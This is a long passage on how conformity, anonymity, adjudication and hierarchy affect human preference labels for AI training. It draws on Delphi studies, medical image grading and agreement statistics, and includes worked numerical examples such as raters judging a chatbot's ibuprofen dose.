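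He compared this to an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. A fixed point of light in a dark room appears to drift, and people asked how far it moves give widely varying answers. When they hear one another's answers, their estimates converge on a common figure within a few rounds, even though the light never moves.

Sackman also criticized the comparisons with meetings. The RAND groups drew their leaders by lot, which few real committees would do. Campbell's groups had no leaders and had to spend a fixed time on each indicator, although by Dalkey's account they could use whatever methods they liked. The 16 indicators were only partly independent, so a 13–2 result is weaker than it looks. In a study by Farquhar, which Delphi's supporters cited less often, face-to-face groups did substantially better at a complex software estimate.

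Sackman's remaining objection was that anonymity leaves nobody accountable. Panellists can blame nameless others for a bad answer, and the director can say the result was only the panel's opinion. Many answers are also hasty. He timed himself on a 207-item Delphi questionnaire and averaged 19 seconds a question.

Sackman anticipated the reply that Delphi was never meant as science and only helped people explore vague questions. He answered that practitioners published the results as considered expert opinion. A company collecting preference labels can't use that defence either, because it treats the labels as answers in training.

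Delphi often works. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed the experiments and counted which method did better. Delphi beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. It beat "statistical groups", whose members answer separately without interacting, in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. These counts don't show how large the gains were.

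The 12–2 result doesn't show whether hiding names helps, since people in a statistical group don't interact either. It does support giving people feedback and a second chance to answer. The groups in the 5–1 comparison did differ in whether names were hidden, but they also differed in feedback and aggregation, as in the RAND comparison. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. One such procedure is the nominal group technique, in which people who can see one another first write down ideas in silence, then present them in turn and vote. If it works as well as Delphi, that would fit Deutsch and Gerard's finding that writing an answer down first reduced conformity more than anonymity did. Armstrong (1999), introducing the review, warned that few studies had tested Delphi's accuracy and that many left out the relevant conditions, so it was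 hard to tell which parts of the procedure mattered.

### Do people change their minds for the better?

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, studied how individuals revise their judgements. They asked 252 people recruited online to make ten yes-or-no forecasts and give a reason for each. For each forecast, the participants then read 6 to 18 unsigned answers with reasons, which the researchers had collected earlier from other people. Two thirds of these answers always disagreed with the participant's own.

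Participants rarely changed their answers, revising just over one in ten even in the conditions with the most changes. About as many changes made an answer wrong as made it right, so accuracy didn't improve overall. Neither the size of the group nor the variety of reasons affected accuracy.

This is less discouraging for Delphi than it sounds, because even people who were right saw a two-to-one majority against them, whereas in a real panel they would usually be in the majority. On eight of the ten questions, most people had started with the right answer. If two thirds were right at first and equal numbers then switched each way, those who were wrong must have been twice as likely to switch. The reasons, or people's own doubts, may have improved some answers, with the artificial majorities cancelling out the gain.

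The format is close to preference rating, with two options, a written reason and no names. It suggests that a revision round would change few labels, so a company would pay for many second answers that repeat the first.

Rounds that share vote counts without reasons can do worse. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016) asked 52 students in Auckland five questions, and the students answered each one ten times. Between rounds, students saw only how many of the people connected to them had chosen each option. They earned ten tokens for a right answer, six for "I am not sure" and none for a wrong one, so they had a reason to admit ignorance.

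On one question, four cards showed 3, 8, red and brown. Students had to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an even number on one side is red on the other. The right answer is 8 and brown, not the tempting 8 and red, because an even number on the back of the brown card would break the rule.

| Question | Wrong at first | Right at first | Right after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
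| Cards | 46% | 25% | 27% |
| Whether a picture has more black or white dots | 16% | 25% | 82% |

At first, about the same share of students knew the answer to each question. On the dots question, most of the others admitted they weren't sure, and they could follow the few who gave a definite answer. The experimenters had told the students that one of them knew it. On the cards question, the definite answers were mostly wrong. On another trick question, about machines making widgets, whichever answer led at first became the group's final answer in every session.

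Girard and colleagues conclude that social influence made confident mistakes worse, although they had no control group that answered ten times without feedback. By the end, students who began unsure were right about half the time, compared with about a quarter for those who began with a wrong answer.

All of this happened even though the students were anonymous and had no names or ranks to defer to. Rounds in which everyone answers at once also avoid the cascades that form when people answer in turn, but a wrong majority can still persuade the undecided. Girard and colleagues cite other research which found that teams do better than individuals on the card problem when they can discuss it, presumably because someone can explain the brown card.

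Dalkey also tested showing reasons and found no benefit, contrary to the evidence so far. In one RAND experiment, people whose answers lay outside the middle half explained them, and everybody then read a summary. This group's medians improved no more than those of a group that saw only numbers. But people guessing about telephones in Africa may have no reasons worth reading. Reasons should help more when a reader can check them, as with the cards or a mistake in a chatbot's arithmetic.

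### Dropouts and visible affiliations

People leave between rounds, and their absence can look like agreement. In the health studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, the average panel had 60 people in the first round and 47 in the last. A few huge panels inflate those averages, but the median also fell, from 31 to 26.

Suppose 21 of 31 panellists, or 68%, support a recommendation. If five of the ten opponents drop out, support rises to 21 of 26, or 81%, and passes the common 75% cut-off without anyone changing their mind. Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026), in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, warn that people who leave may well be busier or more inclined to dissent than those who stay, and that studies seldom report such losses openly.

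They also warn that panellists may still defer to authority in an anonymous panel if they can see where the others work. Their commentary doesn't measure how large this effect is. Bolger and colleagues say that no laboratory evidence yet settles whether Delphi organisers should reveal panellists' status. On a rating project, a rater who begins a reason with "In our hospital pharmacy we always..." gives away their rank.

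### One comparison, seven raters

A parent asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to give a child who weighs 44 pounds, or about 20 kilograms. Response A gives the right dose in one curt line. Response B is friendly and shows its working, but treats the weight as 44 kilograms and so more than doubles the dose. The seven raters must say which response gives the more accurate dose. Their answers in this example are invented.

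In the first round, each rater, working alone, reads both responses and a dosing guide, then records a label (A or B), a confidence from 50% to 100% and a one-sentence reason. The tool locks all three entries.

| Rater | First label | Reason | Revised label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B read pounds as kilograms | A |
| 2 | A | B's dose looks high for a small child | A |
| 3 | A | A agrees with the dosing guide | A |
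| 4 | B | B shows how it got the dose | A |
| 5 | B | A gives a number without explaining it | B |
| 6 | B | B's multiplication is correct | A |
| 7 | B | B uses the right dose per kilogram | A |

The first-round vote is 4–3 for B, which is wrong. A company that stopped here would train its reward model to prefer an overdose.

Before the raters see each other's reasons, the organiser removes names, job titles and workplaces, and merges reasons that make the same point. Raters 4 and 5 both say that B explains its dose and A doesn't, so their reasons become one. That leaves three reasons on each side, so the length of the list doesn't reveal the vote. The tool shows the reasons in random order. Sackman pointed out that a director who selects the comments can push a panel in any direction, so the organiser should keep the original wording for someone else to check.

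To help decide whether to show raters the vote count, the tool adds a count such as "4 chose B, 3 chose A" to the reasons on a random half of comparisons and shows only the reasons on the other half. According to Schifano and Niederberger, an experiment by Barrios and colleagues found that people were more likely to move towards the group when they saw agreement above 75%. On a panel of seven, that means at least six votes to one, so lopsided counts deserve the most suspicion.

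**Collect revised labels.** Each rater answers again, and anyone who switches marks the reason that changed their mind. In the table, raters 4, 6 and 7 see only the reasons, check the prompt, mark the point about pounds and switch to A. The vote is now 6–1 for A. If the raters had also seen the count, rater 2, who only felt that the dose looked high, might have given way to the earlier majority against A. A switch with no reason marked would suggest this.

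Schifano and Niederberger distinguish rules that end a Delphi once enough people agree, after a set number of rounds, or when answers stop changing. Ending on agreement rewards people for giving in. A set number of rounds is the simplest rule and probably the best for rating work. In the RAND experiment that compared questionnaires with face-to-face groups, the questionnaire answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that, which supports stopping after one revision. Rater 5 can then keep B without explaining why.

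The company now has seven first-round labels, seven revised labels, and a record of who changed their label and why. If a rater doesn't come back for the second round, their first label stays in the data and the organiser reports that the revised label is missing.

Raters' confidence is more useful for judging how hard a question is than for judging which raters are accurate. Dalkey found that selecting the people who rated themselves most highly never produced a more accurate group. But when a whole group's average self-rating on a question was high, its answer tended to be more accurate. If the seven raters average 55% confidence, the organiser should probably treat the comparison as hard, however they voted.

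Testing whether revision helps takes many comparisons with known answers, because the organiser can learn only from those on which the majority flips. If one majority in ten flips, 1,000 comparisons will yield about 100 flips, and at least 61 of them would have to go from wrong to right for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The organiser needs 1,000 comparisons with the count and another 1,000 without it.

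That is expensive, because each comparison takes 14 judgements, while many projects pay for only one. The full procedure makes more sense for test items, safety questions such as drug doses, and finding where the guidelines mislead people.

### When no answer is correct

The raters could converge on A because B contained a mistake. If they had been asked which reply was warmer, they might have converged just as closely, even though there would have been no mistake to find.

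Dalkey devoted a chapter to this problem. He proposed three signs that a group making value judgements is at least trying to estimate the same thing, without claiming that such judgements are true or false. The answers should form a sensible pattern, not spread evenly or cluster at opposite ends of the scale. They should converge after feedback. And two similar groups should reach similar answers and move in the same direction.

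Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, then tested Delphi on value judgements. Most sets of answers had a single peak, different groups' answers correlated highly, and people converged about as much as they did on factual questions. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi suits value judgements as well as facts.

The convergence test is weak, since the people watching Sherif's light would have passed it. Two groups can also agree because they share a habit, such as a preference for long answers that everyone learned from the same guideline. The tests are better at showing that a question has no common answer than at showing that a common answer is right.

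Dalkey also mentions, in a footnote, some evidence that people converge very little when reporting their personal feelings. That fits the difference between asking raters for their own taste and asking them to estimate what users in general would like. If a project wants personal taste, raters have no reason to move towards one another, and any convergence is a warning that they have stopped reporting their own taste.

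Running two panels that never see each other's answers can reveal the problem. Suppose the first panel starts at 4–3 for A on warmth and ends at 6–1 for A, while the second starts at 4–3 for B and ends at 6–1 for B. Either panel alone would appear to show strong agreement, but their combined first-round labels split 7–7. The company should record that even split.

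## Settling disagreements by discussion or senior review

A contractor that has promised one label per comparison can't deliver an even split. When raters disagree, it can adjudicate either by having them talk until they agree or by letting someone senior decide.

The GlobalLogic worker who described consensus meetings to the Guardian in September 2025 said the more domineering rater "bullied the other into changing their answers". One anonymous worker's account doesn't show how often this happens. Even if the ratings don't directly affect Google's models, as the company maintains, bullying would distort what Google learns about those models.

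If the same rater wins every argument, the meeting and the other rater's work are wasted. Suppose two raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time. Both are right on 49% of comparisons, both are wrong on 9%, and they disagree on the other 42%. If the same person always wins, the final labels are right 70% of the time, as they would be if that person had worked alone. Having a third independent rater break the ties would raise that to 78% (0.49 + 0.42 × 0.7). A meeting does better than a third rater only if the right answer wins more than 70% of the arguments, which a contractor could check on items with known answers.

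Raters are less likely to settle on the right answer when neither understands the subject. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google asks raters to rate the parts of a prompt they understand, so two raters may well end up discussing a response that neither can fully check. The more persistent rater could then easily win the argument.

Other contractors also use discussion. Scale AI's *Building autoraters for expert level reasoning data* describes the company's process for PhD-level questions. One expert solves the problem, and a second reviews it by solving it blind. If necessary, they discuss it to reach a consensus, and then another person makes a final check. This at least gives the company two independent answers from before any discussion, provided it keeps them.

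### What raters learn from a reviewer

Many raters never meet the person who disagrees with them. They send their labels to a reviewer, who may also have a lead. Even the "super raters" at GlobalLogic have task leads, according to Fortune (2025).

A reviewer may be able to overrule a label, return it or score it. Overruling replaces the rater's answer with the reviewer's, which has little effect on the rater's later work if nobody tells them. Returning a label makes the rater redo the comparison, and a rater paid by the task may earn nothing for the second attempt. Scores can affect a rater for much longer, because the contractor can use them to decide who gets more work.

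Raters also learn what the reviewer likes from returned labels and scores. After thirty returned labels, a rater may notice that the reviewer nearly always prefers the shorter response. The rater can then score well by predicting the reviewer's choices, much as the reward model later learns to predict the raters'. Suppose a rater is 70% sure that the longer response is better but expects the reviewer to choose the shorter one 80% of the time. Choosing the longer response would be honest, but the rater would expect it to pass review only 20% of the time.

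When raters enter the answer they expect the reviewer to give, the reviewer's mistakes become harder to find. Suppose the reviewer is right 80% of the time and the rater 75%, and they judge independently. In 1,000 comparisons, the reviewer makes 200 mistakes, and the rater disagrees with 150 of them. If the rater instead correctly predicts the reviewer's answer on half of the comparisons and enters that, the rater disagrees with only 75 of the mistakes. Agreement between the two rises from 65% to about 83%, so the rater appears to be improving, but the labels on which they agree are right only 85% of the time, down from 92%.

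If the reviewer always makes the final decision, the final labels are the reviewer's own, so they are equally accurate in both cases. But the contractor has lost half of the warnings that the reviewer was wrong.

Raters with little training or time have an extra reason to rely on a reviewer's past verdicts. In the survey of 160 US data workers by Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Of the respondents who had an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A union helped run the survey, so the respondents may be more dissatisfied than most.

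Raters may also be afraid to argue. Levario, a task lead on a team of super raters, told Fortune that workers who challenge the status quo are "intimidated or fired". Levario was talking about a dispute over pay and conditions, not about labels, but a rater who believes this will probably hesitate to disagree with a reviewer.

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) is the best-known fieldwork on hierarchy in data labelling. The researchers spent several weeks at two companies whose workers labelled images. They found that the interests and priorities of people above the workers shaped the labels much more than was suggested by earlier research, which had mostly blamed biased labels on workers' subjective views. The people above the workers imposed categories that could be quite arbitrary, and the workers largely took these categories for granted.

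Raters are right to follow a client's categories when the client has already decided the question, such as what counts as a pedestrian in a street photograph, but not when the client wants evidence on something like a drug dose.

Scale AI's process suggests a partial remedy, which is to have reviewers record their own answers before they see the rater's. The contractor can then count how often reviewers change their minds after a disagreement. If they never do, either they are never wrong or the raters' objections have no effect, and the contractor can use items with known answers to find out which.

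### Agreement within pairs and between them

Raters who have to agree will end up agreeing, so agreement within a group is a poor test of discussion. A better test is whether groups that never talked to each other reach more similar judgments after each has held its own discussion, as with the two Delphi panels judging warmth.

Hofer and colleagues (2000) used this test in *Discussion between reviewers does not improve reliability of peer review of hospital quality*. According to Stelmakh and colleagues' summary, discussion raised agreement within pairs of reviewers but not between reviewers from different pairs.

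If every pair is like the two raters who are each right 70% of the time, raters from different pairs agree on 58% of comparisons before any discussion. If the more domineering member of each pair then wins every argument, agreement within pairs rises to 100%, but agreement between pairs stays at 58%. If pairs instead settle 85% of their disagreements on the right answer, each pair's label is right about 85% of the time and agreement between pairs rises to 74%. Hofer and colleagues' result looks more like the domineering case, but it doesn't prove that anyone was domineering, because tossing a coin to settle disagreements would produce the same pattern.

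### Retina specialists who talked it through

The most detailed evidence on adjudication comes from medical image grading. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, and doctors grade it from photographs as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade photographs alone and then discuss every one they had graded differently. The specialists met face to face to discuss the photographs used to test the final AI system, so they knew who was speaking. All three had the same level of specialist training, and none had formal authority over the others' grades.

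The discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 of 1,813 photographs, making it more severe in 97 cases and less severe in 16. The specialists eventually agreed that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Their first-round majority had found 185 of these (88%), while the individual specialists had found between 74% and 82%.

The majority had graded 22 of the 25 photographs it missed as showing no disease. The panel discussed only photographs on which somebody disagreed, so in these 22 cases one specialist apparently persuaded the other two. Pressure to conform would have pushed the lone specialist to accept the majority's grade.

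The points the specialists argued about help explain this. One of them later examined 193 photographs on which the panel's final grade differed from the majority grade of three general ophthalmologists. In 36% of these cases, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. In another 20%, the disagreement was over whether a mark was a real lesion or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. A specialist who spots a microaneurysm can point it out for the others to check, just as a rater can point out a mistake in a chatbot's arithmetic.

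Discussion also showed that the specialists were following different rules. When grading swelling at the centre of the retina, a related condition, some counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, while the standard protocol counted only those within one. A majority vote would have hidden this difference, and adding more votes would not have resolved it. After the specialists agreed on more precise definitions, many of their disagreements over retinopathy also went away.

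But there was no separate answer key, so the 88% and the individual figures measure how close the first grades were to those the same three specialists later agreed on. By quadratic-weighted kappa, an agreement statistic that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones, one specialist's first grades scored 0.91 against the final grades, and the other two scored 0.82 and 0.80. The majority grade of all three also scored 0.91. We can't tell from these figures whether the highest-scoring specialist graded more accurately than the other two or was more persuasive in discussion.

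Krause and colleagues then used labels settled by discussion to improve an AI system that grades such photographs. They adjudicated only 3,737 photographs, equivalent to 0.22% of the training set's size, and used them to choose the model's settings. The trained model did about as well as individual specialists. The team also enlarged the training set, raised the image resolution and switched to a newer network, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the adjudicated labels. Discussing only a small, important set of items is still a sensible way to limit the cost.

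### Meeting in person or typing

A meeting of three specialists is hard to schedule. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested whether specialists could settle disagreements remotely instead. Five panels of three retina specialists graded the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person. The other four used an online tool in which the specialists took turns reviewing each disputed photograph until they agreed. Two of these four panels also had a rubric that broke the grade into visible features.

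The remote panels' final grades closely matched the in-person panel's, with weighted kappas of 0.948 and 0.943 without the rubric and 0.921 and 0.963 with it. The panels with the rubric needed fewer rounds to agree, and the researchers found no sign that the rubric made the grades worse.

Easy photographs probably account for much of this agreement. Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, also had three retina specialists label 499 photographs, and the specialists agreed on 329 before any discussion. If the five panels found a similar share easy, their labels would have matched on about two thirds of the photographs regardless of discussion. The panels could then disagree quite often on the difficult third and still reach a high kappa.

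The in-person specialists could see and hear one another, while the remote ones worked at different times and exchanged comments through a tool. Because the two setups differed in several ways, the study doesn't isolate the effect of knowing who is speaking. It also didn't pair specialists with trainees, who might have been more likely to give way in person. It does suggest that contractors lose little by replacing meetings with written comments, at least when the raters have equal training.

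In the discussions Schaekermann and colleagues describe, three specialists take turns opening the photograph and explaining their reasoning in a shared thread, and each can change their label during their turn. This continues until all three agree on every diagnosis or each has reviewed the photograph five times. Under this rule, holdouts face the same pressure to give in as they would in a Delphi procedure that continues until enough people agree.

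### Two anonymous panels and a chest X-ray

In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) applied the between-groups test to anonymous written discussion. Nine radiologists formed two groups that never communicated with each other. For each of 1,100 chest X-rays, three radiologists from each group first recorded alone whether they saw any of six findings. If the three disagreed, they discussed the image in writing, one at a time and in a random order, without knowing who the others were.

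The table shows how well the groups agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement. The "any of three" column counts a finding as present if at least one of the three radiologists reported it before the discussion.

| Finding | One radiologist from each group | Majority of three | Any of three | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
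| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Going from one radiologist's opinion to the majority opinion of three raised the average alpha across the six findings from 0.37 to 0.52. Discussion raised it only to 0.55, although it settled 88% of the disagreements within the panels in two rounds. Most of the benefit therefore came from having three independent opinions. Discussion clearly helped with fractures and fluid in the lungs. Its effect on the other findings was small, and agreement on nodules fell.

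Fractures are easy to miss but hard to deny once somebody has pointed one out, so nearly every disputed fracture ended up marked "present". The groups therefore agreed just as well without discussion if they counted a fracture whenever any of the three had seen one. A rating project could treat factual errors the same way. If one rater out of three says that a response confuses pounds with kilograms, somebody should check the prompt, even if the other two found no error.

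Whether a heart is enlarged depends more on where to draw the line. In one case, most of a panel had called the heart normal until the dissenting radiologist convinced them by measuring its width against that of the chest. In another case, the two panels of three experts discussed the same possible collapsed lung and settled on opposite answers, a conflict that a company would have missed if it had hired only one panel.

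The panels also differed in how readily they reported a problem. After discussion, the second panel reported 25 to 66 more cases than the first for every finding except fractures. Perhaps each panel had developed its own standard for how much evidence was enough, or perhaps the second panel's radiologists were more cautious to begin with.

This is good evidence on whether anonymous discussion helps, but it doesn't show whether anonymity itself helps, because no panel discussed the X-rays under their own names. The study also had no scan or later diagnosis to check the answers against. The radiologists had 3 to 21 years of experience, so hiding names may have protected the less experienced ones, but Duggan and colleagues didn't test this.

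### Who should speak first

A contractor that holds meetings has to decide who speaks first. People often advise letting the most junior person start, before they know what the senior people think. Under the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law compiled about 1,800 years ago, junior judges speak first in capital cases.

The trial by Stelmakh and colleagues is the largest test of whether it matters who speaks first. It covered 1,544 papers submitted to the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, all of which looked borderline and had reviewers who disagreed. For about half the papers, chosen at random, the researchers asked the most positive reviewer to open the online discussion and the most negative reviewer to join later. For the rest they reversed the order, so that both sides would take part equally often and only the sequence would differ.

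Reviewers didn't always do as the researchers asked, but the request had a large effect on who opened the discussion. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. If people follow the first speaker, the first group should have had more acceptances, but the conference accepted 21% of the papers in that group and 25% in the second. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The 95% confidence interval runs from eight percentage points fewer acceptances in the first group to one more, so a large advantage for papers with a positive opener is unlikely.

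The reviewers influenced one another. The spread of scores on a paper shrank by about a fifth in both groups, but the average score barely changed. The reviewers who opened the discussion also moved their scores towards those of the other reviewers.

Earlier experiments found that the first proposal in a discussion predicted the group's decision well. Stelmakh and colleagues point out that in two of these experiments the first speaker had volunteered, and people who volunteer may be more assertive in general. In an experiment by Weisband (1992), speakers the researchers picked at random had much less influence than volunteers, although everyone knew the choice was random. If assertiveness explains the effect, making a domineering rater speak last won't help much.

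The researchers also chose the reviewers who spoke first by their scores rather than their seniority, and every reviewer had already filed a review. The result therefore suggests that speaking order hardly matters after raters have given a first-round label, but it is weak evidence about meetings where the team leader speaks first and nobody has written anything down.

Letting juniors speak first in such a meeting can help slightly. Suppose a senior rater is right 75% of the time and two juniors are each right 65% of the time. All three judge independently, know these figures, and say whichever answer seems more likely after hearing those who spoke before them. If the senior speaks first, both juniors should follow, and the group is right 75% of the time. If the juniors speak first, the senior should defer when both disagree with the senior's own reading, and the group is right 76% of the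 time.

In *Information aggregation in debate*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) model experts who want to appear well informed, and find that letting the least able speak first isn't always best. An example with invented figures shows one way this can happen. Suppose everybody knows that the longer response is better in 70% of a project's comparisons. A junior whose own reading is right 65% of the time reads both responses and thinks the shorter one is better. Given the 70%, the longer one still has a 56% chance of being better, so the junior names it. The junior would also have named it after reading both and thinking it was better, so a senior who speaks second learns nothing from the junior's answer. The senior's answer is right 75% of the time.

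If the senior speaks first and names the shorter response, the two possibilities are close enough for the junior's own reading to decide between them, so the junior agrees or objects based on what they saw. If the group accepts the junior's answer in these cases, it is right 78.5% of the time. This requires a junior who is willing to contradict a senior and a group that is willing to listen. If the junior merely repeats the senior's answer, the figure falls back to 75%.

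Asking the junior for a confidence rating solves this problem. The junior would be 56% sure of the longer response after one reading and 81% sure after the other, so the senior could tell the difference. Locking a first-round label doesn't solve it, because the junior would choose the longer response in private too.

### Choosing a way to settle it

The options differ in how much extra work they require and what record they leave. The table assumes that two raters judged the same comparison separately and disagreed.

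| Option | What the company can keep | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the disagreement | Both labels | None |
| Majority vote | Three independent labels | One more rater |
| Anonymous written discussion | First labels, revised labels and reasons | At least one more reading by each rater, and some delay |
| Meeting | First labels and the agreed answer, but usually not the argument | Both raters' time at the same hour |
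| Senior decision | First labels and the senior's answer | One more reading by a more expensive person |

When a question divides people, the best choice is to keep the disagreement, and Coyne recommends recording each side's share. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* illustrates what a single label hides with two comments. Most raters give both comments the same label, but they lean towards "toxic" much more clearly on one of them. Companies can also combine labels with a statistical model. *Annotation, disagreement, and consensus* (2024), a researcher's overview, quotes a finding that such a model gave a measure of certainty for every label, using crowdsourced data that cost less than half as much as the conventional approach.

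If the company needs one answer, a third independent rater is a good default. The third rater is needed only when the first two disagree, so in the running example the company buys an average of 2.42 labels per comparison instead of three and gets the same majority label.

Replacing the third rater with a senior one who is right 85% of the time raises the accuracy of the final labels from 78% to 85%, but only if the senior judges the responses. If the senior instead sides with whichever rater has the higher rank, and that rater is no more accurate than the other, accuracy falls back to 70%. Senior decisions suit the extension role best, provided that the senior is one of the designers.

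Written discussion suits factual questions on which a rater may have spotted something the others missed. The comments can also help train other raters later. Schaekermann and colleagues had ten less specialised eye-care professionals label difficult photographs, then told all of them which answers were wrong. Some could also read retina specialists' discussions of those photographs. This group understood the correct diagnoses better than the rest and was significantly more accurate on new photographs for one of four conditions. The result is promising but tentative, because only ten people took part. If the specialists' reasoning is wrong, the same training will spread their mistake.

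Meetings are most useful for finding out that people have been following different rules, as the retina specialists had. A contractor can hold a meeting about the rule without asking anyone to agree on a label. Once the raters have settled, for example, whether a friendly tone can make up for a small factual error, they can judge the disputed comparisons again in private.

None of these options corrects the comparisons that both raters get wrong, because the raters agree and nobody sees a problem. In the running example these make up 9% of the total, and shared guidelines could make them more common. Scale AI reports that an improved AI checker, which runs after experts have labelled the data, can detect 82% of the wrong answers in its most advanced reasoning dataset, compared with 23% for a single model. Such a checker could send some of the unanimous mistakes back for review, though it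 will be less useful for questions of taste, where there is no wrong answer.

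## Testing whether labels are independent

A project's agreement statistic also rises when raters make the same mistakes. To trust that statistic, a company has to know whether its raters agree because they read the same responses or because they deferred to the same person.

### What kappa and alpha measure

Two raters who toss coins will agree on half of their comparisons, so raw agreement makes raters look better than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

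kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two people sort 100 remarks into statements and requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 remarks and "request" for 50, so they agree on 70%. One chooses "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%. If they chose at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 54%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35, so they achieved about a third of the agreement possible beyond chance.

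Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / chance disagreement

The analyst finds chance disagreement by pooling everyone's labels and calculating how often two labels drawn at random would differ. Alpha for the same 100 remarks is 0.34. Alpha works for any number of raters, allows for missing labels, and can count a near miss on an eight-point scale as less serious than a complete reversal. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, also object that kappa can rise when two raters differ systematically in how often they use each label.

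Neither formula includes the correct answers, so neither can show whether raters' errors are related. Competent raters who work separately should still score well above zero.

Agreement statistics such as kappa therefore require raters to work separately, and a high value can't confirm that they did. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of text-analysis software, requires raters to work from the same written instructions without communicating about the task. Letting them discuss the instructions or settle doubts by consensus produces "deceptively higher" agreement. Artstein and Poesio likewise say that labels from raters who consulted one another can't be used to measure whether other people could reproduce the results. A project that holds consensus meetings should calculate kappa from the labels raters gave before those meetings.

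Many researchers look for an agreement score of at least 0.8, but preference labels can fall far short of that. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 people on a graduate computer science course compared responses to 720 prompts, with two people per prompt. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.40. A contractor that reports 0.8 on similar work may have clearer instructions or easier prompts, or its raters may be conferring.

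The same people also scored each response separately. When Dsouza and Kovatchev derived preferences from those scores, kappa was almost the same, at 0.38. But the prompts on which the two raters strongly disagreed overlapped by only about a quarter between the two formats, so nearly equal kappas can come from disagreements on mostly different prompts.

### The effective number of raters

To measure dependence directly, a company needs comparisons with known answers. For each rater, it records 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, then calculates the correlation ρ between two raters' records. ρ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same errors.

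Suppose there are *n* raters, each rater's errors have variance *v*, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The share of raters who are wrong on a comparison is the average of their errors. The variance of that average comes from *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρ*v* each:

variance of the average = [*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ*v*] / *n*² = *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

For *m* independent raters, the variance would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

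*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Five raters with ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to 5 / 2.2, or about 2.3, independent raters. Ten are equivalent to 2.7, and the total can't exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3, however many raters are added. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the same limit for committees, where averaging can't remove the errors that members share.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to AI judges choosing between pairs of responses. Ten judges had an average ρ of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three judges that were more accurate and came from different companies had a ρ of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4, so using judges from different companies didn't make the errors independent.

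*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on three sets of language questions. Kohli drew the labels for each question at random from a pool of 100, so none could have been copied from another in the sample. The estimates fell below ten because some questions misled more people than others.

An effective number below *n* therefore doesn't prove deference. Suppose raters judge each comparison independently, without seeing each other's answers, and are right 90% of the time on easy comparisons and 50% on hard ones. If half the comparisons are hard, their errors still have a correlation of 0.19 across the whole set. The table compares this case with the earlier examples of five raters who are each right 70% of the time.

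| Five raters | Average ρ | Effective number | All five wrong, per 1,000 | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, all comparisons equally hard | 0 | 5.0 | 2 | 84% |
| Independent, half easy and half hard | 0.19 | 2.8 | 16 | 75% |
| Four copy the senior half the time | 0.35 | 2.1 | 54 | 73% |
| A guideline fixes all answers on 35% of comparisons | 0.35 | 2.1 | 107 | 79% |

The effective number doesn't predict how often the majority is right. The panel with the guideline has a lower effective number than the one facing easy and hard comparisons, but its majority is more accurate.

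The formula is especially misleading when one person influences all the others. Suppose a thousand raters each copy the same senior half the time. Any two copiers both copy on a quarter of comparisons, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25, and the formula counts the panel as about four independent raters. But the majority of a group this large is right only 70% of the time, the same as one rater. Reporting the correlation for every pair would reveal the senior's influence, because each copier's correlation with the senior is 0.5, twice the correlation between two copiers.

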